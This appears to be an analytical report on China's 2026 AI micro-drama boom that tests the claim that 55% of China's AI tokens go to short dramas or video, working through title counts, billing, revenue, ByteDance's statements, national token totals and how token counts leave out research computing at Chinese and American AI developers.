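The official counts rose quickly in the second half of 2026. Yicai Global's *China's Micro-Drama Output Soars Past 2025 Total as AI Production Booms* (2026) reports the NRTA's figure of 430,000 new titles by the end of August. A Beijing industry association put the total at 490,000 by the end of September, and the NRTA's head, Cao Shumin, put it at about 550,000 by the end of October. That was about 17 times the number for all of 2025, which implies around 32,000 titles that year.

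The national industry body, the China Netcasting Services Association, has published a much lower AI share for the first half of the year.

| Period in 2026 | Source of the count | New titles | AI titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | National association | 128,000 | 122,000 (95%) |
| April to June | National association | 239,000 | 153,000 (64%) |
| January to June | National association | 367,000 | 275,000 (75%) |
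| January to August | NRTA | 430,000 | Over 90% |
| January to September | Beijing association | 490,000 | Over 90% |
| January to October | NRTA | About 550,000 | Over 94% |

The association and the NRTA must be counting or classifying titles differently, because the earlier period cannot fully explain the lower share. Xu (2026), in *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year*, notes that the NRTA's August total is only 63,000 titles higher than the association's June total. Even if all of these were AI dramas, the share through August could not exceed 78.6%, and by the same reasoning the share through October could not exceed 83.3%.

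Xu suspects that the difference lies in animated dramas, which one organisation may treat as AI dramas and the other as a separate category. Beijing Review, however, describes all 86,000 of the association's non-AI titles in the second quarter as live action. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that studios released more than two and a half times as many live-action dramas in three months as short dramas of every kind in all of 2025. The number of live-action shoots from January to March had also fallen by three-quarters from a year earlier, according to *China Entrepreneur*'s article on the "face makers" of AI drama (2026).

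The association's second-quarter split therefore looks less reliable than the NRTA's share, although Xu found no published definition from either organisation. The disagreement matters less for judging how many AI titles are made, because even the association counted 275,000 in six months, or about 1,500 a day.

The number of titles is still a poor measure of how much video the industry makes, because dramas vary widely in length. *Guixu* runs for about 96 minutes. A three-person team at Yuhuan Xingchen made a 120-minute drama in two weeks. *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, made by a team of six, has 1,000 episodes of just under two minutes each, so it may contain as much video as 15 or 20 ordinary dramas. None of the published counts gives total minutes.

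### Who watches and who earns

Several sources put the share of hits near 0.5%, but their measures differ. Xu cites figures from the analytics firm DataEye showing that Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, added 221,900 AI and comic dramas in the first half of 2026. Of these, 1,055, or a little under 0.5%, passed 100 million plays. Huang of Kunlun Tech counted about 2,450 hits among the 490,000 titles released by September, which is also 0.5%. However, the titles include live action, and Xinhua does not give Huang's definition of a hit. Zhu's company put the rate for AI dramas at about 0.4%. DataEye's figure for AI dramas in 2025 was 0.16%.

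Xu also cites the national association's figure that AI dramas drew 4% of "core plays" in the first quarter, when they made up 95% of new titles. Xu could not find a definition of core plays and treats the 4% as an order-of-magnitude estimate. DataEye's figures for the Spring Festival holiday also show AI dramas drawing a small share of plays. There were about 50 AI titles for each live-action one, but the live-action dramas drew 25 times as many plays in total.

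AI dramas seem to have gained viewers since then. In the second week of July, four of the five most popular dramas on Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app, were AI cartoons, according to Zhejiang Online. Five titles are too few to show how AI dramas did among the thousands ranked lower, but they are a reason to doubt that the 4% figure still held later in the year.

DataEye valued China's AI short-drama market at more than 22 billion yuan for January to May and forecast 40 billion for the whole year. For both figures to be right, average monthly revenue would have to fall by about 40% after May, from 4.4 billion yuan to less than 2.6 billion. The forecast may be conservative or out of date, or DataEye may have expected the boom to fade.

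DataEye's research director thinks AI dramas may bring in about $7 billion of an overseas market of nearly $10 billion in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *AI Squeezes Profit Margins at Chinese Short Drama Makers* (2026). Advertising to attract viewers takes 60% to 80% of that revenue, so little reaches the people who make the dramas.

Xinhua reports that 98.7% of AI short dramas lose money. This estimate is based on viewing figures rather than producers' accounts. DataEye assumes that a drama needs 50 million plays to break even, and only 1.3% reach that many. DoNews describes a creator who earned 390,000 yuan from 160 million plays, or about 24 yuan per 10,000. At that rate, a drama that cost 50,000 yuan would break even after 21 million plays if the producer spent nothing on promotion. But producers usually pay for promotion, and platforms have since reduced their payments, so DataEye's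 threshold may still be reasonable for many dramas.

In April, Hongguo cut the multiplier it uses to calculate payments from 60 to 40 for lifelike AI dramas and from 50 to 40 for 3D cartoons. The number of active companies making AI dramas to order fell from 1,216 to 698 during the first quarter, according to DataEye. ByteDance is much less exposed to failures than the studios, because it can earn money from their video generation, editing software and advertising before anyone watches a drama. According to Xu, the tokens used to make a drama have already been paid for even if nobody watches it.

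### The regulator's response

On 1 September 2026 the NRTA introduced the first national regulation specifically for short dramas. *Measures for the Development and Management of Micro-Dramas* (2026), whose text the Beijing News published, covers serials with episodes of less than 20 minutes and divides them into three classes. Dramas with large budgets or sensitive subjects, such as politics, the military or religion, need a release licence from the authorities. Those with medium budgets and ordinary subjects need an approval document. For low-budget dramas on ordinary subjects, the platform does the review and assigns a programme number. At 50,000 yuan or less, most AI dramas probably belong in this last class, although the NRTA sets the thresholds separately.

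The regulation also requires a visible AI label on every episode. It lets the NRTA control the proportion and timing of short dramas platforms show, and which ones they recommend. *From wild growth to tech-driven growth in China's AI short drama industry* (Wu, 2026) adds that platforms may not use recommendation algorithms designed to addict viewers.

The NRTA also wants platforms to make sure studios have permission to use people's faces and voices. In March, a blogger known as Baicai discovered that an AI drama, *Peach Blossom Hairpin*, had given a greedy minor character the blogger's face, costume and make-up, taken from a set of photographs. The producers changed the face after the complaint spread online.

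By mid-September 2026, platforms had taken down 68,000 short dramas that year for breaking the rules, including dramas that were vulgar, pirated or unsuitable for children. More than 90% of the removed material was AI-generated. Since AI dramas also made up more than 90% of new titles, this share does not show that they broke the rules more often than live-action ones.

The NRTA favours live-action dramas over AI ones. China.com.cn's *NRTA: strong support for live-action micro-dramas* (2026) reports that at a press conference on 17 September, the official in charge of online programmes called live action the main force for high-quality work. The regulator has told platforms to set up special sections for live-action dramas and to fund them. Xinhua's report on the NRTA's position (2026) says that on 5 November another official summed up the policy as "support live action, regulate AI". Live-action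 dramas would get help with money, recommendations and awards, while the aim for AI dramas was to hold the volume steady and raise the quality.

The NRTA followed this with a two-month campaign against shoddy, vulgar and formulaic short dramas. It also expects a person to review every title before release. At the average rate for January to October, that would mean reviewing about 1,800 titles a day.

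## Testing the 55% figure

Short dramas alone almost certainly do not account for 55% of China's tokens. Their share is about 7% on generous assumptions and less than 2% on more typical ones. It is harder to set a limit for all video generation, because nobody publishes how many advertisements, game clips and amateur videos Chinese users generate, but ByteDance's statements make 55% unlikely for that broader category too. The figure may describe a narrower group of customers, or someone may have mistaken a share of revenue for a share of tokens.

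### The remaining 6%

China's official total for March 2026 was 140 trillion tokens a day. COL's shares leave 6% of that, or 8.4 trillion tokens a day, for chatbots, search and all other uses.

Chatbots could fit into this. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, was the first Chinese AI app to pass 100 million daily users, according to China Newsweek. For 100 million people, 8.4 trillion tokens is 84,000 each per day, enough for about 170 answers of 500 tokens. Ordinary chatting could still stay within 6% after counting several other popular chatbots and the earlier conversation that the software resends with each question.

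AI agents are harder to fit into the 6%. A 100-step agent task can process 5 million tokens. About 1.7 million such tasks a day, in a country of 1.4 billion people, would use the entire 6% and leave nothing for chatbots, search or translation. COL's percentages are therefore possible only if Chinese users did little agent work outside programming and marketing when the data was collected.

### Qian's estimate

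Qian tested the claim by estimating how many tokens it takes to make all the dramas. The NRTA counted 430,000 titles from January to August, and Qian assumed that AI generated every one entirely and that each had 20 ten-minute episodes, or 200 minutes. That makes 86 million minutes of finished video. ByteDance's billing rule gives 48,600 tokens per second for 1080p video at 24 frames per second, so the finished video comes to about 251 trillion tokens.

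Qian then assumed that ten seconds of video were generated for every second kept, which raises the total to about 2,500 trillion tokens. At 140 trillion a day, China used about 34,000 trillion tokens over the eight months, so the dramas' share is 7.4%.

The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Qian's value | Other value | Dramas' share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles made with AI | 100% | 75% | 5.5% |
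| Length of a title | 200 minutes | 100 minutes | 3.7% |
| Resolution | 1080p | 720p | 3.3% |
| Seconds generated per second kept | 10 | 4 | 2.9% |
| Seconds generated per second kept | 10 | 30 | 22% |
| National total per day | 140 trillion | 500 trillion | 2.1% |

Most of Qian's values are high. *Guixu* runs for about 96 minutes, many studios generate cartoon dramas at 720p, and most studios report fewer than ten attempts per usable shot. If titles run for 100 minutes at 720p, studios generate four seconds for each second they keep, and 90% of titles use AI, the share falls to 0.6%.

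To reach 55% with Qian's other assumptions, studios would have to generate about 75 seconds of video for every second they kept. Some make dozens of attempts at their most difficult shots, but studios would need to do this for every shot in every drama, including the many low-budget ones. Computing for *Guixu* cost 2,000 yuan per finished minute, which would buy about 43 million tokens at the price of Seedance 2.0. If all 430,000 titles had used that many tokens per minute and each had run for 200 minutes, their share would have been 11%.

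Qian's estimate also omits dramas that studios abandon before release, dramas they make for foreign audiences, and the tokens they pay for when they supply video as input. If supplied video doubled Qian's token count, and unreleased and overseas dramas added another half, the share would be 22%, still well short of 55%.

The 55% figure for AI short dramas in CAICT's September report is even harder to reconcile with CAICT's own numbers. According to China Newsweek, the same report gives a national total of 500 trillion tokens a day for June. If AI dramas used 55% of that, and each 90-second episode took 5 to 10 million tokens, as CAICT says, studios would have been making at least 27.5 million episodes a day. That is 41 million minutes of finished video a day, enough to match Qian's eight-month output in just over two days.

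### How many tokens China uses

Every share depends on the national total, and the published totals differ widely. People's Daily Online's *Daily token calls up more than a thousandfold* (2026) gives 140 trillion tokens a day for March, up from about 100 billion in early 2024. The March figure came from the National Data Administration, and People's Daily Online was still using it in November. CAICT also used it in a report on green computing, which Wen's *Green Computing Power Development Research Report* (2026) summarised in August.

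A few weeks later, CAICT put the June total at 500 trillion tokens a day. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) had already reported that figure on 28 August. According to *Token economy gathers pace* (2026), in People's Posts and Telecommunications News, officials at a government briefing on 15 July spoke of "several hundred trillion" tokens a day, which fits 500 trillion better than 140 trillion.

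Both totals start from 100 billion a day in early 2024, which suggests that they belong to one series. The Paper's *CAICT report: large-model prices rebound* (2026) describes another CAICT study, in which June's level is nearly four times that of December 2025. If the totals do belong to one series, December's level would have been a little over 125 trillion, and the growth is odd. Use would have risen by only about a tenth from December to March, a period that includes the launch of Seedance 2.0, and then more than tripled from March to June.

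Agents could explain part of the jump. TechNode notes that agents repeatedly retrieve information, read context and call other software, and reports that Tencent's Hunyuan 3 model had 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2. But the two institutions may also have counted different things. If growth was steady from December to June, CAICT's figures would put March at about 250 trillion, not 140 trillion.

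China Telecom's research institute forecasts a total of 100,000 trillion tokens for 2026, an average of 274 trillion a day, according to National Business Daily's *China's token demand grows explosively* (2026). This doesn't match CAICT's figures either. If use grew steadily to 500 trillion a day in June and then stopped growing, the year's total would be about 147,000 trillion. The institute also expects 350 times as many tokens in 2030 as in 2026. That requires use to grow 4.3-fold a year, but the forecast gives the growth rate as nearly twelvefold.

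None of the press accounts explains how the institutions counted tokens, or whether the totals include video tokens, tokens that companies use internally, repeated input that the provider has cached, and sales to foreign customers. TechNode says only that the 500 trillion measures total model processing, not the number of users or models. People's Posts and Telecommunications News says the industry still lacks uniform standards for measuring and pricing tokens. If the 140 trillion excludes all video, adding Qian's video tokens to it only lowers their share from 7.4% to 6.9%.

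The June total makes a bigger difference. If use had been 500 trillion tokens a day throughout the eight months, the dramas' share would be 2.1%, but that is too low because use was smaller in the winter. If use grew steadily from December to June and then stayed flat through August, the eight-month total would be about 86,000 trillion tokens and the share 2.9%. Qian's choice of the March total therefore favours COL.

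### What 55% would cost

Short dramas are a business, so their token use should bear some relation to the industry's revenue. If they used 55% of the 140 trillion daily tokens, that would be 77 trillion tokens a day. At Volcengine's price for Seedance 2.0, 46 yuan per million tokens, they would cost 3.5 billion yuan a day, or 1.3 trillion yuan ($190 billion) a year.

DataEye expects the Chinese market for AI short dramas to be worth 40 billion yuan in 2026. At 3.5 billion yuan a day, the industry would spend that much on tokens in less than 12 days. Even the entire Chinese short-drama market, including live action, was worth a little over $14 billion in 2025, according to the industry report that China Newsweek cites. Most AI dramas lose money, so studios may well spend more than they earn, but not 30 times as much.

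Volcengine's contracts lead to the same conclusion. KrASIA's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, based on reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, says that from April customers had to sign an annual contract for at least 10 million yuan to get the full version of Seedance 2.0. Some paid 50 million yuan at once. Paying for 77 trillion tokens a day would take about 129,000 of the 10-million-yuan contracts. DataEye counted 698 active companies making AI dramas to order in the first quarter. If each had spent 50 million yuan a year, together they could have bought about 1.5% of the March token total.

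Cheaper models narrow the gap but don't close it. Even if the whole 40 billion yuan went to tokens and none to wages, scripts or advertising, buying 77 trillion tokens a day for a year would require a price of about 1.4 yuan per million. Seedance Pro Fast, a budget version, costs about 7 yuan per million through the reseller Segmind. KrASIA reports that Seedance's rival Kling offers discounts of 20% to 30%, but that Seedance 2.0 has no discounts, even for other ByteDance businesses such as the short-drama app Hongguo.

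A check like this would be much weaker for AI use in general. The Paper gives an average price of 13.46 yuan for Chinese models, apparently per million tokens. At that price, 140 trillion tokens a day would cost almost 690 billion yuan a year. Customers probably pay far less than that, because many of those tokens go to free chatbots and the companies' own products. The check works better for dramas because most studios buy their video generation from someone else.

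### Video other than dramas

COL's category also includes advertising, games and amateur video, so the estimates above don't set an upper limit for video generation as a whole. Subtracting Qian's estimate of about 10 trillion tokens a day for dramas from 77 trillion leaves 67 trillion for other video. That would be enough for about 620 million five-second clips a day at 720p.

Jimeng, a ByteDance service known abroad as Dreamina, is the leading Chinese app for making AI videos. China Newsweek cites different counts of its monthly users, ranging from 10 to 16 million. If all 16 million used it every day, each would have to make 39 clips to reach 620 million a day. To reach the June total, each would have to make about 150 a day.

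Other apps also generate video, and advertisers can use software to produce thousands of versions of a clip automatically. COL may have counted some of that advertising under e-commerce and marketing instead. So such numbers are a reason to doubt the 55% figure, but they can't rule it out.

### ByteDance's reply

The best evidence on video generation as a whole comes from ByteDance, which makes the leading Chinese model. On 19 October Liu Xing, who heads public relations for ByteDance's Doubao, wrote on the social network Weibo that COL's figure was "somewhat unreliable". Liu said only about 10% of ByteDance's total computing power went to training and running video generation models. Yicai and other media repeated the statement within hours (*Only about 10% of ByteDance's computing power goes to video models*, 2026).

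The Beijing News's *Doubao denies that over half of domestic computing power makes feel-good dramas* (2026) also reports an exchange below the post. A commenter argued that video models use fewer tokens than language models, because language models take in so much text, especially when agents work through many rounds of conversation. Liu replied, "Indeed so."

Liu had reasons to play the figure down. ByteDance sells Seedance to drama studios and distributes their work through Hongguo and Douyin, and the headlines made that business look like a waste of national resources. Liu didn't say what period the 10% covers, and no outsider has checked it. It fits what people inside the company told 36Kr. According to KrASIA, Seedance has high priority at ByteDance but ranks behind the language models and trains on less advanced processors.

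The 10% figure contradicts the popular headline for ByteDance, but it doesn't directly test COL's claim about tokens. ByteDance's total computing power includes training and presumably also runs the recommendation and advertising systems of Douyin and TikTok, so its text models may use only a small part of the other 90%. If Seedance needed half as much arithmetic per token as a text model, as it might on the lowest estimate for Seedance 1.0, video could be 55% of ByteDance's tokens while text models used 16% of its computing power. If Seedance needed the same amount per token, text models would have to use only about 8% for video to reach that share.

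Liu's answer to the commenter is more relevant, although it was two words long in English and may have been about models in general rather than ByteDance's records. If video makes up less than half of ByteDance's tokens, its share must be higher at other companies for the national figure to be 55%.

China Newsweek reports that Doubao's models processed more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June. If this includes Seedance, ByteDance's video accounted for less than 90 trillion. But 55% of the national 500 trillion is 275 trillion. Video would therefore have to make up at least 185 trillion of other companies' 320 trillion tokens, or 58%. If the 180 trillion excludes Seedance, video's share at other companies would have to be at least 68%.

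Those other companies include Kuaishou, which owns Kling and is large in video, but also Alibaba, Tencent, and three companies that compete with ByteDance mainly in language models: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Video seems unlikely to take a larger share of computing power at these companies than at ByteDance, whose video model had no real rival in China, according to 36Kr's interviews. ByteDance's size makes this the strongest argument against the 55% figure for the country, even though it depends on a spokesman's reply to a comment.

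### Evidence for a share above half

Huang Ying, a vice president in Runjian's token business, disagrees with Liu. Huang told *World Journal* on 19 October that, from Runjian's perspective, more than half of tokens go to video generation. Qian reports two reasons: people who use AI to create content are more active than other users, and pictures and video need far more computing than text. The second reason suggests that video takes a high share of computing power. It supports a high share of tokens only because providers' billing rules also assign high token counts to video.

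Runjian operates what the industry calls a token factory, a computing centre that sells access to many companies' models and charges by the token. *The inference turning point has arrived* (2026), a promotional article, says Runjian's centre in Nanning produces about 200 billion tokens an hour. That is 4.8 trillion a day, or 3.4% of the March total and about 1% of the June total, so Huang can see a small part of the market. The same article describes the centre as well suited to agents and real-time programming, so its customers may not be mostly video makers.

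Huang also has a commercial interest in high demand for tokens. Shortly before the interview, Runjian announced a one-year order worth $200 million, described in Eastmoney's *Runjian signs a $200 million overseas token order* (2026). The customer will send its requests from abroad to processors in Nanning. If Huang's share includes such orders, it partly reflects foreign demand rather than how China uses AI. Still, Huang works for a token seller with no obvious connection to COL and arrived at a similar figure, which makes it more likely that COL's 55% came from some real sample.

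That sample could cover only a small part of the country's AI use. A reseller that specialises in creative tools would handle mostly video. A cloud company might also record mostly video if it counted only paying business customers and left out its own chatbot. Some programming could be missing too. The DoNews column *"US AI raises productivity, Chinese AI makes mindless fun": a false proposition?* says that many programmers at large Chinese companies write code with Claude, whose tokens appear in American accounts. If the missing programming tokens equalled the 15% in COL's count, adding them would lower video's share from 55% to 48%.

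COL's figure may also be a share of revenue. Tan Daize, the head of Volcengine, told 36Kr that more than half of the company's revenue from selling access to models in 2026 had come from Seedance. KrASIA names COL among the studios that signed up for Seedance 2.0, so COL could have heard something similar from Volcengine. Nobody has shown that the 55% came from Volcengine, but more than half of revenue could easily have been repeated as more than half of tokens.

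Video's share of revenue is much larger than its share of tokens because video tokens are expensive. KrASIA says that video models can cost dozens of times as much per unit as language and speech models. If Seedance brought in 55% of revenue and each of its tokens cost 30 times as much as a text token, video would make up 4% of the tokens Volcengine sold. If text tokens were priced at CAICT's average of 13.46 yuan, the price ratio would be 3.4 to 1 and video's share of tokens would be about 26%.

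Even if the 55% token share is correct, the same arithmetic makes it doubtful that it came from Volcengine's paying customers. Seedance would have had to bring in 97% of revenue if its tokens were priced 30 times as high as others, or about 81% at 3.4 times. Tan's "more than half" is consistent with both figures, but the head of Volcengine would probably have used a stronger phrase for 97%.

Liu Zun, who heads DataEye's research institute, told China Newsweek that the 55% covers tokens used in inference and includes the text that accompanies video. That could mean scripts, storyboards and prompts, which would make the category broader than video generation. COL's record doesn't include this description, and Liu did not explain how DataEye knew it.

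### What platform logs record

Cloud companies keep detailed records. As APPSO explains, a training job usually enters a computing cluster as a separate task, and the scheduling and billing records include its model, how many processors it uses and for how long. For inference, each model has its own address for receiving requests, so the provider can count its requests, tokens and generation time. ByteDance could therefore calculate exactly what share of its tokens comes from video models.

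Finding out what the tokens were for is much harder. One drama may use text, image, video and speech models from different companies, so no single provider would see the whole production. A provider that classifies customers by industry might count all of a drama studio's requests as short drama, while one that classifies requests by type of model would count the script as text.

Customer accounts are also a poor guide to how the generated video is used, because some customers are intermediaries. KrASIA describes small companies pooling their orders to reach the 10-million-yuan minimum for Seedance 2.0. Small Design, a production company that also signed a contract, runs its own AI creation platform. In such cases, Volcengine may see one large customer even if the clips are used in dramas, advertisements and personal videos. Resellers such as Segmind add another step between Volcengine and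 the end user.

A national breakdown by type of model would be far easier to produce than one by purpose, since the large platforms already have the counts. It would show how much of China's token use goes to video, though not how much of that video goes into short dramas.

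## What the 15% says about research

COL's 15% is almost no help in estimating how much computing power China devotes to research. It is a share of the tokens that users consume, and it covers only writing software with finished models. Most of the computing that AI developers do for research doesn't produce tokens for sale. At Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers listed in Hong Kong, research and development (R&D) accounted for roughly 70% of computing spending in the first half of 2026. Both companies are too small to represent the country, but their accounts show how much computing a token count can leave out.

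### What counts as software development

Most of the tokens in this category probably come from ordinary programming, such as a bank's engineers fixing a payment app, a hobbyist generating a game, or an agent testing code overnight. Z.ai, formerly known as Zhipu, sells models for this kind of work. According to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), coding accounts for more of its models' output than any other use. The tokens a games company uses when it pays Z.ai for a coding agent belong in COL's 15%, but the computing Z.ai uses to train its next model doesn't appear in COL's figures.

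Some research uses coding tools. Z.ai reports that AI now does most of the code generation, bug fixing and test writing in its R&D. An agent running on its GLM-5.3 model also helped engineers build the software that serves a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash. If COL's data included such internal use, part of the 15% would be AI research. In other sciences, the tokens a biologist uses to have an agent write a data-analysis script would count as software development, while those used to have a chatbot explain a paper would fall into the remaining 6%. COL's categories don't separate any of this work from commercial use.

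The 15% may also have quickly become outdated. Z.ai says the number of tokens its platform processes rose more than 40-fold from the start of 2026 to the end of August. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, it tested the model anonymously on OpenCode, a coding tool, and OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Users ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days, or about 10 trillion a day. Applying COL's 15% to the March national total gives 21 trillion tokens a day for all software development. One new model reached about half that amount within a week, though many of the test's users were probably outside China, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

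### Computing without a customer

Training a model also involves processing tokens, but no customer orders or pays for them. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3-Flash on data it describes as "30T-scale", presumably 30 trillion tokens. That is less than half of what users put through the model during the six-day test. Adding training tokens to the national count would therefore barely change it, even though each one takes about three times as much arithmetic as a token processed for a user. The extra arithmetic is for calculating how to adjust the model's parameters.

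The final training run is also a small part of the computing needed to develop a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the R&D computing costs in Z.ai's and MiniMax's listing documents with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of R&D computing costs at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to running experiments at different scales, generating artificial training data, testing ideas, and training models that the companies never released.

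Denain and Wu usually had to estimate the cost of a run from the number of operations:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak speed reached × 3,600) × price per processor hour

Training GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 18 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens would take about 3.2 trillion trillion operations. Denain and Wu assume that a processor with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second runs at 15% to 35% of that speed in this kind of training and costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, the run cost between $4 million and $18 million. Z.ai spent about $317 million on R&D in the first half of 2026, so a single run of this size would account for only 1% to 6% of the total. In that time, Z.ai also developed several other models and did further training on this one.

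Research can also involve a lot of inference. Z.ai describes using one model to solve problems and another to check the solutions, then training on the ones that pass. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Both methods generate large numbers of tokens inside the company, so even a perfect separation of training from inference would count some research as inference.

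Scientific simulation may involve no tokens. A conventional weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into a grid and repeatedly calculates how air, heat and moisture move between the cells. A university or state computing centre can measure that work in processor hours or operations, but not in tokens.

### Xu Xiaoke's argument

Xu Xiaoke argues in *Guangming Daily* that the headlines turned a pattern of commercial use into a claim about national science. Ordinary people making videos and institutions doing scientific computing use different services and infrastructure. Major research projects rely partly on internal clusters and models the institutions run themselves, which market surveys don't capture. Xu concludes that even accurate commercial data would not show that China neglects research.

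Xu gives no figures, but Z.ai's accounts support part of the argument. Large companies and public institutions pay Z.ai to install models on their own machines, mainly for data security and control, and can then use the models without buying tokens. These installations brought in 129 million yuan in the first half of 2026, but that was a fifth less than a year earlier, and some customers moved to Z.ai's cloud service, which bills by use. Revenue is an imperfect guide to how much models are used this way, because anyone can also download and run Z.ai's open models without paying for an installation.

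Private clusters are less important to the two companies' own research. According to Denain and Wu, cloud providers supply all of MiniMax's R&D computing and most of Z.ai's. Token counts miss this research, even when it runs in a commercial data centre, because cloud companies don't bill it by the token.

Token counts can miss video too. A studio that runs Alibaba's Wan on its own processors uses computing power without buying any video tokens. In the summer of 2026 MiniMax released another video model, H3, that customers can run themselves. Counting private use would therefore add to both research and video, and Xu gives no reason to think it would add more to research. Because the data can miss private use, Xu is right that the 15% can't show that research is neglected, but it also can't show that research is well supplied.

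### What Z.ai and MiniMax spend

The listing documents give the clearest division between R&D computing and inference for users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, used them to separate the two. The table adds rough estimates for 2026, based on Z.ai's half-year results and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Company and period | R&D computing | Computing to serve users | R&D share of the two |
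|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2026 (estimate) | $245 million | $104 million | 70% |
| MiniMax, January to June 2026 (estimate) | $228 million | $96 million | 70% |

The 2026 results give R&D spending as a single total, so the estimates of R&D computing costs are that total minus the pay of all employees, including those in sales and administration. Z.ai spent 2,131 million yuan on R&D and 482 million on staff, which leaves 1,649 million yuan, or $245 million. MiniMax spent $296.9 million on R&D and $68.9 million on staff, which leaves $228 million. These remainders may be too high because they may include some data purchases and other costs, but subtracting the pay of staff outside R&D lowers them too much. For Z.ai in the first half of 2025,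 the same method gives about 1.1 billion yuan, while Epoch AI found a figure of roughly 1.3 billion in the listing document.

The estimates use each company's entire cost of sales as the figure for serving users. This is probably too high, because it includes work such as installing models for customers. But companies sometimes record computing for free users as a marketing expense, which cost of sales excludes. Even if all of Z.ai's and MiniMax's selling expenses were computing for free users, R&D would still account for about 65% at each company.

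Z.ai's results allow another check. The company says that revenue from its cloud platform per yuan of computing, for training and inference combined, rose by about 14 times in a year. Revenue from the platform rose 28-fold, so total computing spending must have roughly doubled, to between 2.6 billion and 2.8 billion yuan. Subtracting the whole cost of sales leaves at least 1.9 billion yuan for R&D, or 73% of the total, which is close to the 70% in the table. However, Z.ai doesn't define computing "investment" precisely, and it may include equipment or payments for later use.

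The 79% for MiniMax in 2025 is somewhat uncertain because sources disagree about the period the R&D computing spending covers. Epoch AI's breakdown gives $142 million for nine months, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025. If the money covers twelve months and MiniMax spent it evenly, the share for the nine months would be about 74%.

Spending on serving users is growing much faster than spending on research at both companies. Z.ai's cost of sales rose more than sevenfold in a year, mainly because of computing fees, while its R&D spending rose by a third. Another year of the same growth would make serving users the larger expense. CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) puts MiniMax's R&D spending for 2025 at $253 million. Figures in MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) imply a cost of sales of $59 million.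 R&D spending was therefore 4.3 times the cost of sales in 2025, and the ratio fell to 3.1 in the first half of 2026. Z.ai's share sale in July could change its balance again, since it raised 27.2 billion yuan, almost 13 times the company's R&D spending for the half-year.

Some of the R&D computing at these companies goes to video, so R&D computing is not the same as basic science. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02, a video model, took about 40% of the computing for MiniMax's final training runs in 2025. Their central estimate is $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. This spending counts as both video and R&D, although the popular claim treated short dramas and R&D as separate shares of one total.

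### The largest American laboratories

Epoch AI's estimates for American companies also give research a large share. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing about equally between R&D and inference in 2025. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so about $8 billion went to each. In 2024 it spent $6.8 billion, including about $5 billion (74%) on R&D.

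These totals probably exclude the computing that Microsoft did to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. In Epoch AI's high estimate, including it would add 25% to OpenAI's capacity. Because all of it is inference, the R&D share for 2025 would then fall from 50% to 40%.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which puts research at 60% of the total. Epoch AI based the inference figure on press reports of the company's revenue and profit margin, and it calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative. Sacra, a research firm that covers technology companies, reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That total combines research with serving customers, so it doesn't show whether research's share has changed.

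Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Because the much larger American companies show a similar pattern, the high research shares at Z.ai and MiniMax are unlikely to be peculiar to two small firms. At all four companies, research took at least about 40% of the computing, and a count of users' tokens would include none of the training.

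### A company with 55% video tokens

Suppose a company spends 100 million yuan on computing, half on training and other research and half on serving users. In its customer records, 55% of tokens are for video and 45% are for text. If a video token takes half as much computing as a text token, video accounts for 38% of the computing for users, as in the earlier calculation. That costs 19 million yuan, or 19% of the whole budget, even though video makes up 55% of the tokens in the records.

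The table repeats the calculation for other ratios and research shares. The first column of results uses Deloitte's estimate that inference takes two thirds of AI computing, and the last column uses a research share like that of Z.ai and MiniMax.

| Computing per video token, relative to a text token | Research takes one third | Research takes half | Research takes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 19% | 11% |
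| 1 | 37% | 28% | 17% |
| 4 | 55% | 42% | 25% |
| 87 | 66% | 50% | 30% |

Each percentage is the share of the company's total computing budget that goes to making videos for users, assuming every operation costs the same. If half the budget goes to research, this share cannot exceed 50%, however much computing a video token takes.

If video models took 40% of the research half, as Hailuo 02 did of MiniMax's final training runs, they would add 20 million yuan to video's total. The total would then be 39 million yuan with the lowest ratio in the table and almost 70 million with the highest. Two companies with identical token records could therefore use very different shares of their computing for video. ByteDance says video takes about 10% of its computing. That figure includes training, so it avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how much the company spends on research overall.

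### The national total

How China divides its AI computing between research and serving users is unknown. Z.ai and MiniMax together spent perhaps $670 million on computing in the first half of 2026. A national estimate would need comparable figures from ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, and from the universities, state laboratories and public computing centres that do their own research. Companies that mainly use other developers' models may do little training, so including them would lower the research share. Even the five leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

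Money would be an imperfect common measure. Denain and Wu point out that processors often sit idle during experiments while companies wait between runs or fix errors, so a yuan spent on research may buy fewer operations than a yuan spent on a final training run.

The amount that goes to basic science is even harder to estimate, because the companies' accounts don't separate it from product development. Finding out whether Chinese scientists have enough computing power would require records from the centres they use, showing how much time they requested and received, and how long they waited.

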